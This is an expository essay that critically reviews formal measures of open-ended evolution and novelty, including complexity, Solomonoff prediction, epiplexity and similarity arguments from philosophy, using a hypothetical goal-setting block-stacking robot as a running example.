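Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, use this limit as a benchmark. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment". The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules it follows, do not repeat for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated organism of the same size. It shows innovation if its sequence of states differs from every sequence that an isolated organism could produce under a fixed rule. An organism that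 does both is open-ended. In one example, an organism stays in state 6 for a step and then moves to state 4. Under a fixed rule, it would have stayed in state 6 forever, so the rule must have changed.

They tested the definitions on elementary cellular automata, which are rings of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. A ring of w cells has 2^w states, so an isolated organism must repeat a state within 2^w steps.

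In the experiments, the organism's rule can change at every step in one of three ways. With state-dependent rules, the program compares how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the organism and in the environment, which is a second ring with a fixed rule. It flips a bit of the organism's rule if the corresponding pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment. In one example, only the pattern 101 meets this condition, so the third bit flips and the rule 00011110 becomes 00111110. With environment-driven rules, the environment has eight cells, and their values become the organism's next rule. With random rules, each bit has a 50% chance of flipping.

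The table shows the percentage of sampled runs in which the organism was open-ended.

| Width of organism | State-dependent, environment equally wide | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

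Adams and colleagues conclude that state-dependent rules are the only one of these mechanisms that scales. Environment-driven rules did better for narrow organisms, but their success rate fell steeply as width increased, and no run succeeded at a width of eight. State-dependent rules kept working, and larger environments helped.

This result comes partly from the definition of scaling, which holds fixed how the organism changes its rule. The environment-driven version needs exactly eight environment cells to specify a rule, so enlarging the environment would make it a different mechanism. The paper's title calls the mechanism universal, but five widths, none above seven cells, are thin evidence for that.

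More than 99% of the environment-driven and random runs passed the innovation test, as did between about 30% and more than 99% of the state-dependent runs, depending on size. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that fewer runs would pass a comparison with a wider class of fixed rules.

Someone also has to draw the boundary of the organism. A three-cell organism has eight states, so it counts as unbounded if it goes more than eight steps without repeating. If its state includes the eight bits of its changing rule, it has 11 bits and 2,048 states, and the limit rises to 2,048 steps. If the boundary also includes the environment, the state-dependent system is isolated and deterministic, so it cannot be open-ended. Adams and colleagues accept this and say that only a part of a larger system can be open-ended.

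A few cells in the middle of a huge automaton with a single fixed rule may keep showing new patterns long after their own recurrence time. Adams and colleagues do not count this trivial case as innovation, because a larger isolated automaton would produce the same patterns. Yet their state-dependent organism is also part of a larger isolated system with a fixed rule. It counts as innovative only because this larger system is not an elementary cellular automaton, the class they chose for comparison.

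The same issue would arise for the robot with the blocks if a visitor brought it different ones every week, because its goals might then never repeat. The robot would be open-ended if the visitor was counted as part of the environment, but not if the boundary included the visitor and everything else that affects the robot.

### Counting loops that last

Another proposal tries to exclude noise by giving credit for patterns that recur. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose nodes are either on or off. A table determines each node's next value from the current values of a few other nodes. Biologists use such networks as rough models of genes that switch one another on and off. A deterministic network always settles into a loop of states, and each loop can represent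 a type of cell.

Their score for a run of T steps is

Ω(T) = (1/T²) · Σ dⱼkⱼ

where kⱼ is the number of states in loop j and dⱼ is the number of steps the network spends there. In a run of 1,000 steps, a network stuck in a single state scores about 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.001. A network that jumps to a new state at every step scores no more than that. One that spends 500 steps in a loop of 100 states and then 500 in another such loop scores about 0.1, ignoring the time it takes to recognise each loop.

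Entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and resistance to compression would rank the random jumps highest. López-Díaz and colleagues compared these measures with Ω and found that noisy runs could have many new states but a low Ω, while runs with structured repetition had a higher Ω. Ω therefore distinguishes lasting patterns from both noise and complete stillness.

But Ω does not measure the number of different patterns. A network that spends all 1,000 steps in one loop of 100 states also scores about 0.1. López-Díaz and colleagues write that Ω grows without limit as the number of loops does, but their argument shows only that an upper bound on Ω grows. Neither the length of a loop found during a run nor the time spent in loops can exceed the length of the run, T, so Ω(T) can never exceed 1.

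The procedure for finding loops can also exaggerate their length, because it measures from the first time a state appeared. Suppose a network stays in state A for 400 steps, moves to B for one step, and then returns to A for the remaining 599. The procedure records a loop of 401 states when the network returns, and the score is about 401 × 599/1,000,000 = 0.24. Without the one-step interruption, the score would have been 0.001. This error cannot happen in a deterministic network, but the networks with the highest scores in the experiments all involved randomness.

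López-Díaz and colleagues ran 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, each for a million steps. In sparse networks that updated all nodes at once, the highest scores came from occasionally replacing the whole set of lookup tables with another. When the wiring was uneven and the order of updates random, the same method scored close to zero. They infer that variability is not enough unless it suits the network's structure. They show only the settings with the best scores, which favours each method somewhat.

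For any fixed, finite set of states, Ω approaches zero as the run gets longer, since it cannot exceed the number of states divided by the run length T. They therefore call it a diagnostic for a finite run, and acknowledge that the result depends on which variables one records, how one groups the states and how long one watches. Two states that differ only in a hidden variable look the same, so the network can seem to repeat itself when it does not.

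The nodes are also fixed in advance, so a score computed from them cannot detect a new kind of variable. Two of the researchers later made this kind of change central to open-endedness, which *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines as the reconstruction of the variables, measurements, means of action and norms on which a system's future survival depends.

### Complexity without noise

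A more general approach measures an artifact by how hard it is to describe. Its algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program whose output is x

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to give them is to list them. A measure of novelty based on complexity alone would therefore give random noise a high score.

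*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) first considers a simple definition in which a system is open-ended if a more complex state always comes later. A program that just counts through every string of zeros and ones in order would meet this definition, because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given level.

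Researchers who want to measure novelty without an observer look for measures that give low values to both regular and random strings. One such measure, sophistication, splits a near-shortest description of a string into a program that holds the structure and an input that holds the rest, and counts only the program's length. For a million coin tosses, the program can be "print the input", so sophistication is low even though the input is long.

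Another measure is logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from a near-shortest description. A list of coin tosses has little depth, because its shortest description is roughly the list itself, which a program can print quickly. A table of the best move in every chess position would be deep, because a short program could produce it from the rules but would take an immense time. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use a variant of depth in their proofs.

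They call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity on measures like these keeps rising without large drops. They then ask when such a system is adapted, meaning that a short program can compute a description of the environment from the system's state. In a simple case, the description might be the location of food on a grid.

Their main theorem is that if the adapted states are strongly open-ended, no program can list the times at which they occur. It applies to deterministic systems with infinitely many states. The reasoning starts from the fact that anyone who knows the rule, the starting state, the environment and t can reproduce the state at step t. The state's complexity therefore cannot exceed the combined complexity of these four by more than a constant. Only t changes, and even after a trillion steps it takes about 40 bits to write, plus a small overhead.

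If a program could list the adapted times, a fixed program together with the number i could describe the i-th adapted state. Most numbers have no structure of their own, so for infinitely many values of i, nearly all the structure would be in the fixed program. Sophistication would keep falling back to about the same level, apart from a term that grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of i, so it could not grow steadily. Therefore, if complexity does grow steadily, no program can list all the adapted times, or even infinitely many of them.

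This makes the definition very hard to use. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues base their example of a strongly open-ended system on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. No computer could run that system, because it would have to determine whether arbitrary programs ever stop. No general procedure can compute K or sophistication either. A file-compression program such as the one Hintze used gives only an upper limit on K.

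*From Entropy to Epiplexity* cites a theorem by Chaitin that every formal system has a limit L and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. This limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. A highly sophisticated string must also be highly complex, so nobody could prove that a particular artifact's sophistication is much above the limit.

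Even in theory, someone has to specify the environment and decide how short a program must be for a state to count as adapted. To measure sophistication, someone also has to decide how much longer than the shortest description a description may be, and small changes in this tolerance can have a large effect on the result.

### The ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff instead constructed an ideal observer. His predictor starts with every program that might be producing the data and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. After each observation, it drops the programs that predicted something else and uses the weights of the rest to predict what comes next.

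Suppose the source is a deterministic program of 10 bits. Its initial weight is 1/1,024, and the predictor never drops it, because its predictions are always right. The probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence is therefore at least 1/1,024, however long the sequence gets. Surprise in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, and the surprise from each observation adds up to the surprise of the whole sequence. For a source of n bits, this gives

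total surprise ≤ −log₂(2⁻ⁿ) = n

The 10-bit program can thus cause at most 10 bits of surprise over its entire run. If the source is partly random, the same limit applies on average to the surprise beyond what someone who knew the source would experience.

A goal generator of 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, can cause at most about 80,000 bits of surprise, excluding surprise from random numbers and outside input. If a goal must carry at least one bit of surprise to count as new, the generator can produce at most about 80,000 new goals. A robot that set 200 of them a day would run out within about 400 days. It could still set goals it had never set before, just as a counting program never repeats a number, but the predictor would assign nearly all of them a high probability.

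Measuring surprise with Solomonoff's predictor doesn't depend on any particular person's expectations. If a computer can run another predictor using a program m bits long, Solomonoff's predictor accumulates at most about m bits more surprise than that predictor, even over an endless run. It therefore has a better claim than any other observer to represent what all capable observers would eventually expect.

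However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one to the other, but that constant can be large. In a language with a single short command for the whole 10,000-byte generator, the limit would fall from 80,000 bits to a handful. In an awkward language, it could be millions of bits. The limit is finite in every language, but its value depends on the language as well as the generator.

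A closed system that follows a fixed program therefore cannot keep surprising the ideal predictor. Novelty can last only if the observer is less than ideal or if something keeps entering the system from outside. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a system with a fixed state description, transition mechanism and starting condition cannot generate irreducible new information, and that connecting finitely many such agents doesn't help. The calculation above supports this, since two 10,000-byte generators that interact only with each other have a joint limit of about 160,000 bits. Hegelich and colleagues consider lasting external memory necessary for going further. By the same calculation, memory that starts empty would not raise the limit unless something outside the system wrote to it.

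Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor. It needs the combined weight of all the programs that fit the data, but some programs run forever without producing any more output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Running more programs for longer can approximate the predictor, but there is generally no way to tell how close the approximation is.

Any predictor someone could build would also lack its guarantee. Suppose a program contains a copy of the predictor, uses it to predict the next bit, and then outputs the bit to which the copy gave the lower probability. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor and needs only slightly more computing power, but it causes at least one bit of surprise at every step, forever. Its output is also not learnable under the 2024 definition, because the predictor's forecasts never become better than a coin toss.

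### Observers with limited computing power

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* starts from the limits of real observers. Suppose an observer has to describe some data using a model that runs within a time limit T. The total length of the description is the length of the model's program plus the surprise that remains when the observer uses the model to predict the data. The observer chooses the program P* with the shortest total:

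P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], among programs that run within time T

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can extract. The remaining surprise is the data's time-bounded entropy, which looks random to the observer.

For example, an observer might have three models of a 1,000-bit record. A model in which every bit is a coin toss takes 20 bits to describe and leaves 1,000 bits of surprise, for a total of 1,020. One that captures the main pattern takes 150 and leaves 600, a total of 750. A more detailed one takes 500 and leaves 300, a total of 800. The 750-bit description is the shortest, so the epiplexity is 150 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600. If a faster computer let the observer use a model that takes 200 bits and leaves 100, the same record would have an epiplexity of 200 and an entropy of 100.

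Pseudorandom number generators show how much the time limit matters. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that, as far as cryptographers know, no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Suppose a generator stretches 128 bits into a million. The string contains little information beyond the seed and the generator's program for an observer with unlimited computing power, but almost a million bits of entropy and hardly any structure for an efficient observer who lacks the seed.

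The researchers also trained language models to predict the state of a ring of 64 cells after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton. Each automaton's rule is eight bits long, and each experiment used the same amount of data. With rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so the data had little structure or randomness. With rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high entropy but no measurable epiplexity. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which indicates high epiplexity.

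Rule 54 also had the highest average Ω among the automata that López-Díaz and colleagues tested. But Ω was high for rules 90 and 150 too, because simple arithmetic can produce very long exact loops. Algorithmic complexity could not explain these differences in difficulty, since all the rules are equally long.

One can roughly estimate epiplexity from a training curve by adding up how far the loss at each step is above the final loss. If the losses are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. If the loss stays at 8 throughout, the estimate is 0. This estimate is usually several times as large as the one from a more rigorous but slower method, although the two methods rank datasets similarly. In both methods, the observer is a neural network whose architecture and training budget somebody has to choose.

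The order of the data can also affect how much structure a model extracts from it. The researchers trained models on chess games written either with the moves before the final position or with the final position first. Both versions contain the same facts, but working out the moves from the final position is harder. With enough computing power, the models extracted more structure from the version with the final position first.

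Observers with limited computing power may also have more to learn from a system than its program contains. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit in a few lines, and someone with unlimited computing power could simply run them. Other observers have to learn which shapes recur, how they move and what happens when they collide, and describing all this takes longer than stating the rules. The 80,000-bit limit on the goal generator therefore does not restrict how much a person could learn from its goals.

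Even so, an observer's learning can accumulate indefinitely only if its resources grow. A program with a fixed limit of a million steps can read at most about a million bits of itself, so it cannot hold more structure than that. To make room for new structure, it has to give up some of the old, like the reader who forgot earlier Wikipedia articles.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a learner can discover a great deal from the output of a market simulator, but that this epiplexity can collapse if the learner is also given the simulator's code. An engineer with the robot's 10,000 bytes would have less to discover than a visitor who sees only its goals. But the code is useful for prediction only to someone with enough computing power to run it. Even someone who knows rule 30 has to calculate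 what happens over 48 steps. If the robot's program allows no shortcut, an engineer whose computer is no faster than the robot's can't know the next goal before the robot sets it.

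## Whether every measure presupposes a model

Every attempt to remove the observer still required someone to choose, for example, where an organism ends, which programming language to use or how much computing time to allow. There are two arguments that some such choice is unavoidable, one based on the concept of similarity and the other on the concept of open-endedness.

### The ugly duckling theorem

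The argument from similarity has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A goal is new if it is not the same as any goal in a comparison set, so a verdict of novelty needs a criterion of sameness.
2. Logic alone does not favour any one criterion.
3. Therefore, a verdict of novelty is relative to a criterion.

The pattern-recognition theorist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that supports the second premise. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

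The four goals of the block robot that were distinct when we compared success states show how the proof works: red on blue, stacking three, stacking four and the louder drop. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each goal, such as "names a colour". Two predicates count as one if they are true of exactly the same goals, so each predicate corresponds to a list of the goals it is true of. Each of the four goals can be on the list or off it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. If two goals share a predicate, both must be on its list, but each of the other two can be on or off, so any two goals share 2 × 2 = 4 predicates.

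The table lists the shared predicates for two of the pairs.

| Stack three and stack four | Stack three and louder drop |
|---|---|
| requires a stack of three or more | has a prime number on the robot's list |
| does not mention sound | needs no more than three blocks |
| does not name a colour | does not name a colour |
| is one of the four goals | is one of the four goals |

If every predicate counts equally, stacking three has as much in common with a loud drop as with stacking four. The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, illustrates the problem by measuring resemblance as the number of predicates two things share divided by the number true of at least one of them. With four distinguishable goals, that is 4/12, or one third, for every pair. With n distinguishable goals, there are 2ⁿ predicates and each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them,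 so the fraction is still one third. The fraction is undefined if there are infinitely many predicates, but Blumson points out that the problem already arises in small finite cases, so infinity can't be its source.

James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, whom Blumson quotes, come close to accepting the result. In a discussion of biodiversity, they write that classifying by overall similarity is hopeless. If any characteristic at all counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are equally alike.

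"Has a prime number on the list" and "requires a stack of three or more" are each true of exactly two of the four goals, so they have the same logical standing. Most people would say that having a prime number on a list is not a serious respect in which goals can be alike, but the reason for preferring one property to the other must come from something other than logic. The practical conclusion on the pattern-recognition website 37steps is that somebody needs a good idea of which features to choose, as the designer does when choosing a behaviour characterization for novelty search.

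Nelson Goodman made the argument famous among philosophers. One of his examples, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, is luggage at an airport. A bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

Goodman also invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that learning from experience therefore requires distinguishing predicates that one can project onto new cases from those that one can't. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*,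 treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one type of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

A word like "grue" can also hide a change of goals. We can call a goal "stoisy" if a robot sets it before noon and it is about stacking, or sets it later and it is about noise. A robot that switches from stacking to noise at noon sets stoisy goals all day. A robot that keeps stacking stops setting stoisy goals at noon, so in this vocabulary it is the one whose goals have changed.

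In logic, two goals are the same if every predicate true of one is true of the other. But logic gives no way to choose which differences to ignore, so by this criterion any difference makes a goal new, and stacking three blocks while the lamp is on is as novel as the first goal about sound.

This establishes the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow yet. Even if logic doesn't single out a criterion, facts about the world might, so the argument needs a further premise that nothing outside logic does so either. Most replies deny this further premise.

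### Natural properties and natural kinds

According to Blumson (2019), the standard solution is to distinguish natural properties from unnatural ones. The philosopher David Lewis held that any two things share infinitely many properties, but only the natural ones make them alike. His examples came from fundamental physics, such as mass, charge and spin. Blumson objects that ordinary things do not usually resemble each other in these respects. Goals have no mass or charge, so comparing them would require natural properties at a higher level.

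David Armstrong tried to limit the list of properties with general rules. He rejected negative properties, such as not being red, and "either-or" combinations of two properties, but he held that anything with two properties also has the property of having both. Suppose a goal is both noisy and difficult. "Noisy" is logically equivalent to "noisy, or noisy and difficult", which is an either-or combination, so the rules exclude it unless "noisy" and "noisy and difficult" are the same property. By the same reasoning, "difficult" must also be the same property as "noisy and difficult", and therefore the same property as "noisy". Blumson, following John Bacon, concludes that under Armstrong's rules each thing has only one property, and that two different things never resemble each other.

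Blumson therefore keeps all the properties but gives them different weights. Suppose an observer of the robot gives a weight of 3 to requiring a stack of three or more, a weight of 1 to needing no more than three blocks, and a weight of zero to every other property. Stacking three has both properties, stacking four has only the first, and the louder drop has only the second. Stacking three then has a resemblance of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 to stacking four and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 to the louder drop. If the observer swaps the weights of 3 and 1, the two resemblances swap as well.

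Logic puts some limits on the weights. Blumson proposes that the property "A and B" should weigh at least as much as A or B alone, and that "A or B" should weigh no more than either. He also wants "red or orange" to weigh more than "yellow or purple", because red and orange things look alike. His first rules, modelled on probability, made this impossible if all four colours had equal weight. He relaxed the rules to permit it, but they still don't require it. He leaves open whether the weights measure how natural a property is, as Lewis thought, or how important it is to somebody, as Goodman thought.

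Naturalness rules out some criteria for the block goals. The robot could renumber its list without changing any goal, so having a prime number on that list is not a natural property of a goal. But naturalness doesn't settle whether stacking four blocks is new. Both stacking goals require at least three blocks, but only one requires at least four. These properties both concern the number of blocks in a stack, and neither seems more natural than the other.

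Quine (1969) considers similarity as fundamental a notion as identity or negation, but finds no satisfactory way to define it in logical terms, including by counting shared properties. He explains our sense of similarity partly by evolution. Animals whose groupings led to bad predictions were less likely to survive, so the groupings we find obvious tend to support good predictions. In his view, science can replace these groupings with better ones.

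On this approach, two goals belong to the same kind if what we learn about one helps us predict things about the other. Stacking three and stacking four plausibly belong together, since the same facts about balance apply to both. Knowing about balance helps little in predicting noise, which is why "stoisy" goals are a bad kind. This constrains how goals can be grouped, because an observer can test whether a grouping improves predictions. But a grouping may help with only some predictions. In the earlier comparison, robot B was the best at stacking three and the worst at stacking four, because its arm was too short. An observer therefore has a reason to group the two goals when predicting whether a tower will fall, but to separate them when predicting which robot will succeed.

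### Causal role and selection

One could instead classify goals by what they do inside the robot. Suppose an engineer replaces "put the red block on the blue one" with "put the blue block under the red one" in the robot's memory. If the robot makes the same movements as before, the two sentences have the same causal role and express the same goal. Under this criterion, whether two goals are the same depends on how the robot works, and the engineer can test it by experiment.

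But the result depends on which effects count. Suppose the robot also invents goals by changing the last colour in an old sentence. From the first sentence it might get "put the red block on the green one", and from the second "put the blue block under the green one". These goals require different towers, so the original sentences have different roles in producing later goals, even though they have the same role in controlling the arm. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) make a similar point about levels of organisation. An elephant and a bacterium it carries may be on the same level if both are components of one larger mechanism, but they are on different levels if the mechanism is the elephant itself and the bacterium is one of its components.

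Selection might determine which effects count. Channon relied on a similar idea when he ignored the parts of Geb's genetic rules most prone to harmless mutation. If the robot keeps some goals and drops others, one could count two goals as different only if the difference affects which ones it keeps. "Red on blue" and "blue under red" would then be the same goal if the robot always kept both or dropped both. The robot's behaviour, rather than an engineer's sense of what is interesting, would determine whether two goals differ.

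But selection can also merge goals that are clearly different. If the robot keeps any goal on which it is improving, and it is improving equally at stacking and at making noise, the two count as the same goal by this criterion. One could also require that they survive for the same reason, but someone would then have to decide how specifically to describe the reasons. "It is improving" applies to both goals, while "it is improving at balancing blocks" applies only to stacking.

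Causal role and selection are the best replies to the argument from similarity because they refer to differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. They rule out many criteria but leave more than one, and the choice among those depends on which process the observer wants to explain.

### When a system leaves its model

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any current model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure built on that model. They think attempts to quantify open-endedness miss the point and that researchers should try to understand the mechanisms that produce it rather than simply measure it.

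The distinction between models and metamodels helps explain what it means to leave a model. Stepney helped develop it as a co-author of the 2016 paper by Banzhaf and colleagues. A metamodel supplies the concepts for a model, much as the key to a map lists its symbols, so it limits what the model can describe. If a biologist models a cell's chemistry with ordinary equations for concentrations, the model can't represent where the molecules are or what happens to them by chance, but one built from individual agents can represent both.

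Banzhaf and colleagues call a change within the model variation, a change to the model innovation, and a change to the metamodel emergence. Changing an integer from 4 to 5 is variation, and changing it to 0.5 is innovation if the model allowed only whole numbers. Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) keeps the three classes but renames them. His examples are simulated creatures with bodies, and the last column adds the block robot.

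| Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | Simulated creatures | Block robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| variation | exploratory | limbs of a new length | a new position for the red block |
| innovation | expansive | legs, where creatures had only slithered | positions for two blocks at once |
| emergence | transformational | flight, where creatures had only moved on land | the first goal about sound |

The robot gets a new goal space in both of the last two rows, so second-order goal novelty can be either innovation or emergence. Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor counts continuing exploratory novelty as open-ended, because a fixed space may be too vast for evolution to explore within the lifetime of the universe.

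The same extinction can be a variation or an innovation, depending on how a biologist models it and not on anything about the animals. It is a variation if the biologist keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, and an innovation if the biologist deletes the species from the model.

If only innovation and emergence count as open-ended, the claim that an open-ended system leaves its model is true by definition. That doesn't show that any such system exists, and Banzhaf and colleagues doubt that one could continue forever in a finite universe. If each entity consists of ten entities from the level below, an entity nine levels up contains a billion of the smallest parts. A computer or a planet would eventually run out of parts for new levels.

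A model can also be detailed enough that the system never leaves it. For example, a complete description of a program's code and memory covers every state the program can reach. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish between an engineering model, which specifies what the code should do, and a scientific model, which describes the behaviour someone observes when it runs. Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument is plausible for scientific models, which refer to things like parasites and species. It is false for a complete description of the code, but such a description doesn't identify which states contain a parasite.

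### What the measures found in Stringmol

Stepney and Hickinbotham support their argument with eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of symbols that work as small programs. When two strings bind, one can copy the other. The copying is imperfect, so mutants appear, and some are parasites, which other strings copy but which do not copy others in return. The experiments originally tested whether spreading the strings out in space protects them against parasites. Spreading them out did protect them, but the runs also produced various new behaviours as strings and parasites adapted to each other.

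The researchers first used generic measures that would work for many evolving systems. According to Channon and colleagues, the main one was Droop and Hickinbotham's measure of non-neutral evolutionary activity, meaning activity that chance alone does not explain. Such a measure can show that selection favours certain strings, but not how those strings deal with parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham therefore designed further measures specific to some of the innovations they had found.

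This is good evidence that generic measures are not enough. Nobody can discover an innovation using a measure designed for it, because somebody has to notice the innovation before designing the measure. But the study measures a great deal, and the generic measures kept working when the new behaviours appeared. There were still strings to count, though the counts did not describe what was new about them.

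Some measures built on a model can detect when a system develops goals that the model can't describe. Suppose someone measures a robot's novelty by counting distinct target positions, and the robot then acquires a microphone. The count is still correct, but it misses every goal about sound. A count of goals with no target position, which relies on the same model, would rise from zero as soon as the robot set such a goal. That would show that the model is no longer adequate, but the count couldn't describe the new goals or distinguish them from one another.

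Banzhaf and colleagues even suggest combining their classification with existing measures. An analyst would first sort new components into variation, innovation and emergence, and then use activity statistics to see whether each type continues. The results would depend on the model used for sorting, but they would still be quantitative. The argument therefore makes a strong case that no single measure based on a fixed scientific model will describe everything an open-ended system does, but it does not show that measuring open-endedness is pointless.

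### A learning observer with a fixed loss

Hughes and colleagues directly reject the conclusion, writing that quantifying open-endedness is "both possible and important". Their definition seems well suited to a system that outgrows the models made of it, because it assumes that the observer's current model will fail. If the robot starts setting goals about sound, an observer who expected only goals about stacks will predict wrongly at first, then predict better after observing more of the new goals.

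The definition lets the observer's model change but not its loss function, which the observer must choose without knowing the system. Suppose the loss is the squared distance in centimetres between the predicted target position and the actual one. The observer predicts a target 10 cm along the table, but the robot decides to make a 65-decibel noise by dropping a block at 12 cm. If the observer records the place of the drop as the target, the loss is only 4, even though the robot has never set this kind of goal before. If the observer records only the noise level, the loss is undefined because there is no target position.

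The observer could avoid this by choosing a more general loss, such as the number of bits needed to encode a complete description of the goal. Nearly any goal has a description, so the loss would still be defined after the robot acquired a microphone. But it would also count differences nobody cares about. A familiar stacking goal, strangely worded, might take more bits to encode than a short sentence in which the robot first mentions noise.

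Changing the loss when something new appears would also make earlier and later losses hard to compare. A loss of 5 on the old scale and 3 on the new one would not show that the observer had learned anything, because the two numbers measure different errors. The observer would have to recalculate the earlier losses on the new scale, which is possible only if the records contain what the new scale requires. If the new scale includes loudness, for example, and nobody recorded how loud the earlier goals were, the observer can't recalculate those losses.

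Hughes and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that a system's departure from its model makes measurement impossible. Their observer can keep replacing its expectations while the loss stays the same. But the loss still determines which kinds of mistake count, and a fixed loss may not reflect the change that matters most.

### New vocabularies and new verifiers

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe two gaps between current AI systems and open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing and reusing new basic concepts, which they call primitives, instead of recombining those already supplied. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping when its value may only become apparent later.

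One proposed formal test for a useful new primitive uses a family of tasks and a search budget, which limits how long the system can look for a solution. A primitive passes if it shortens the descriptions of the solutions by more, in total, than the length of its own definition, and also brings within the budget at least one class of tasks that was previously out of reach.

Suppose the robot's programs for stacking three, four, five and six blocks take 20, 30, 40 and 50 symbols, and its search can find only programs of up to 45 symbols, so it can't find the one for six. The robot then defines a new command, "add a block on top", which takes 25 symbols to define and shortens each program to 8. The total for the three tasks it could already do falls from 90 symbols to 25 + 24 = 49, and its search can now find the program for stacking six.

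The calculation above leaves out the tasks that were previously impossible, but Cao and Yang's formula, as written, includes them. It assigns an infinite length to any task whose solution cannot be reached, and adds up the lengths for the whole family. In the example, the total before the new command is therefore infinite, and a command that took a million symbols to define would meet the compression condition as easily as one that took 25. The condition becomes a real test only if one leaves out those previously impossible tasks.

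Even with this correction, the result depends on the tasks, the budget and the language the system already has. A robot able to search programs of up to 60 symbols could already stack six blocks, so the same command would not count for that robot. Cao and Yang make this dependence explicit by defining the property "with respect to" a task family and a budget. Their test shows that one can measure a change of vocabulary without claiming that it is new for everybody.

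The verifier gap is harder to measure. Cao and Yang argue that concepts such as entropy and the gene owe much of their value to later theories, experiments and technologies. A judge using only the standards available when these concepts were introduced could not have seen this value. They add that rewarding a system for compressing its experience better doesn't solve the problem, because the measure of improvement still depends on current experience and the current idea of what counts as compression.

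This argument concerns value more than novelty. A person could have recognised entropy as a new concept without knowing whether it would ever be useful. The argument does apply to measures that also require novelty to be interesting, because an evaluator who can't yet see a concept's use may reject it as a curiosity.

Cao and Yang also rank systems on four levels, from L0 to L3. An L0 system searches for answers with a fixed vocabulary and no feedback loop. An L1 system repeatedly improves its answers using a fixed verifier, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do when they search for better algorithms. L2 includes DreamCoder, which stores recurring fragments of its programs as new commands and reuses them. An L3 system would invent its own concepts and revise its own standards. They write in July 2026 that no current general system clearly reaches L3.

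The ladder is useful for asking what a system can change, but its levels are based on Cao and Yang's judgement, not test scores. In one of their examples, a model that has never learned any mathematics sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system would invent the concept of number from such scenes, but they present this as a thought experiment. A system at L3 would also be difficult to evaluate. Outsiders who kept their own standards might miss what its new standards revealed, but if they adopted the system's standards, it would be judging itself.

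### Relative but not subjective

Both arguments support the view that novelty is judged relative to something, such as a criterion, a model or a loss. That alone does not make the judgment subjective, in the sense of being correct merely because someone thinks so. A mountain's height is a matter of fact even though it is relative to a baseline, usually sea level, and would be a different number if measured from the sea floor.

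Banzhaf and colleagues give an example in which the relativity has practical effects. A physicist describes a storm as a pattern in moving air. A government treats a storm that meets the legal definition of a hurricane as an entity with a name, and its arrival can release money for reconstruction. The government could have adopted another definition, but once it has adopted this one, whether a particular storm meets it can be checked with instruments. The definition also has physical effects, such as the new dykes built with the money.

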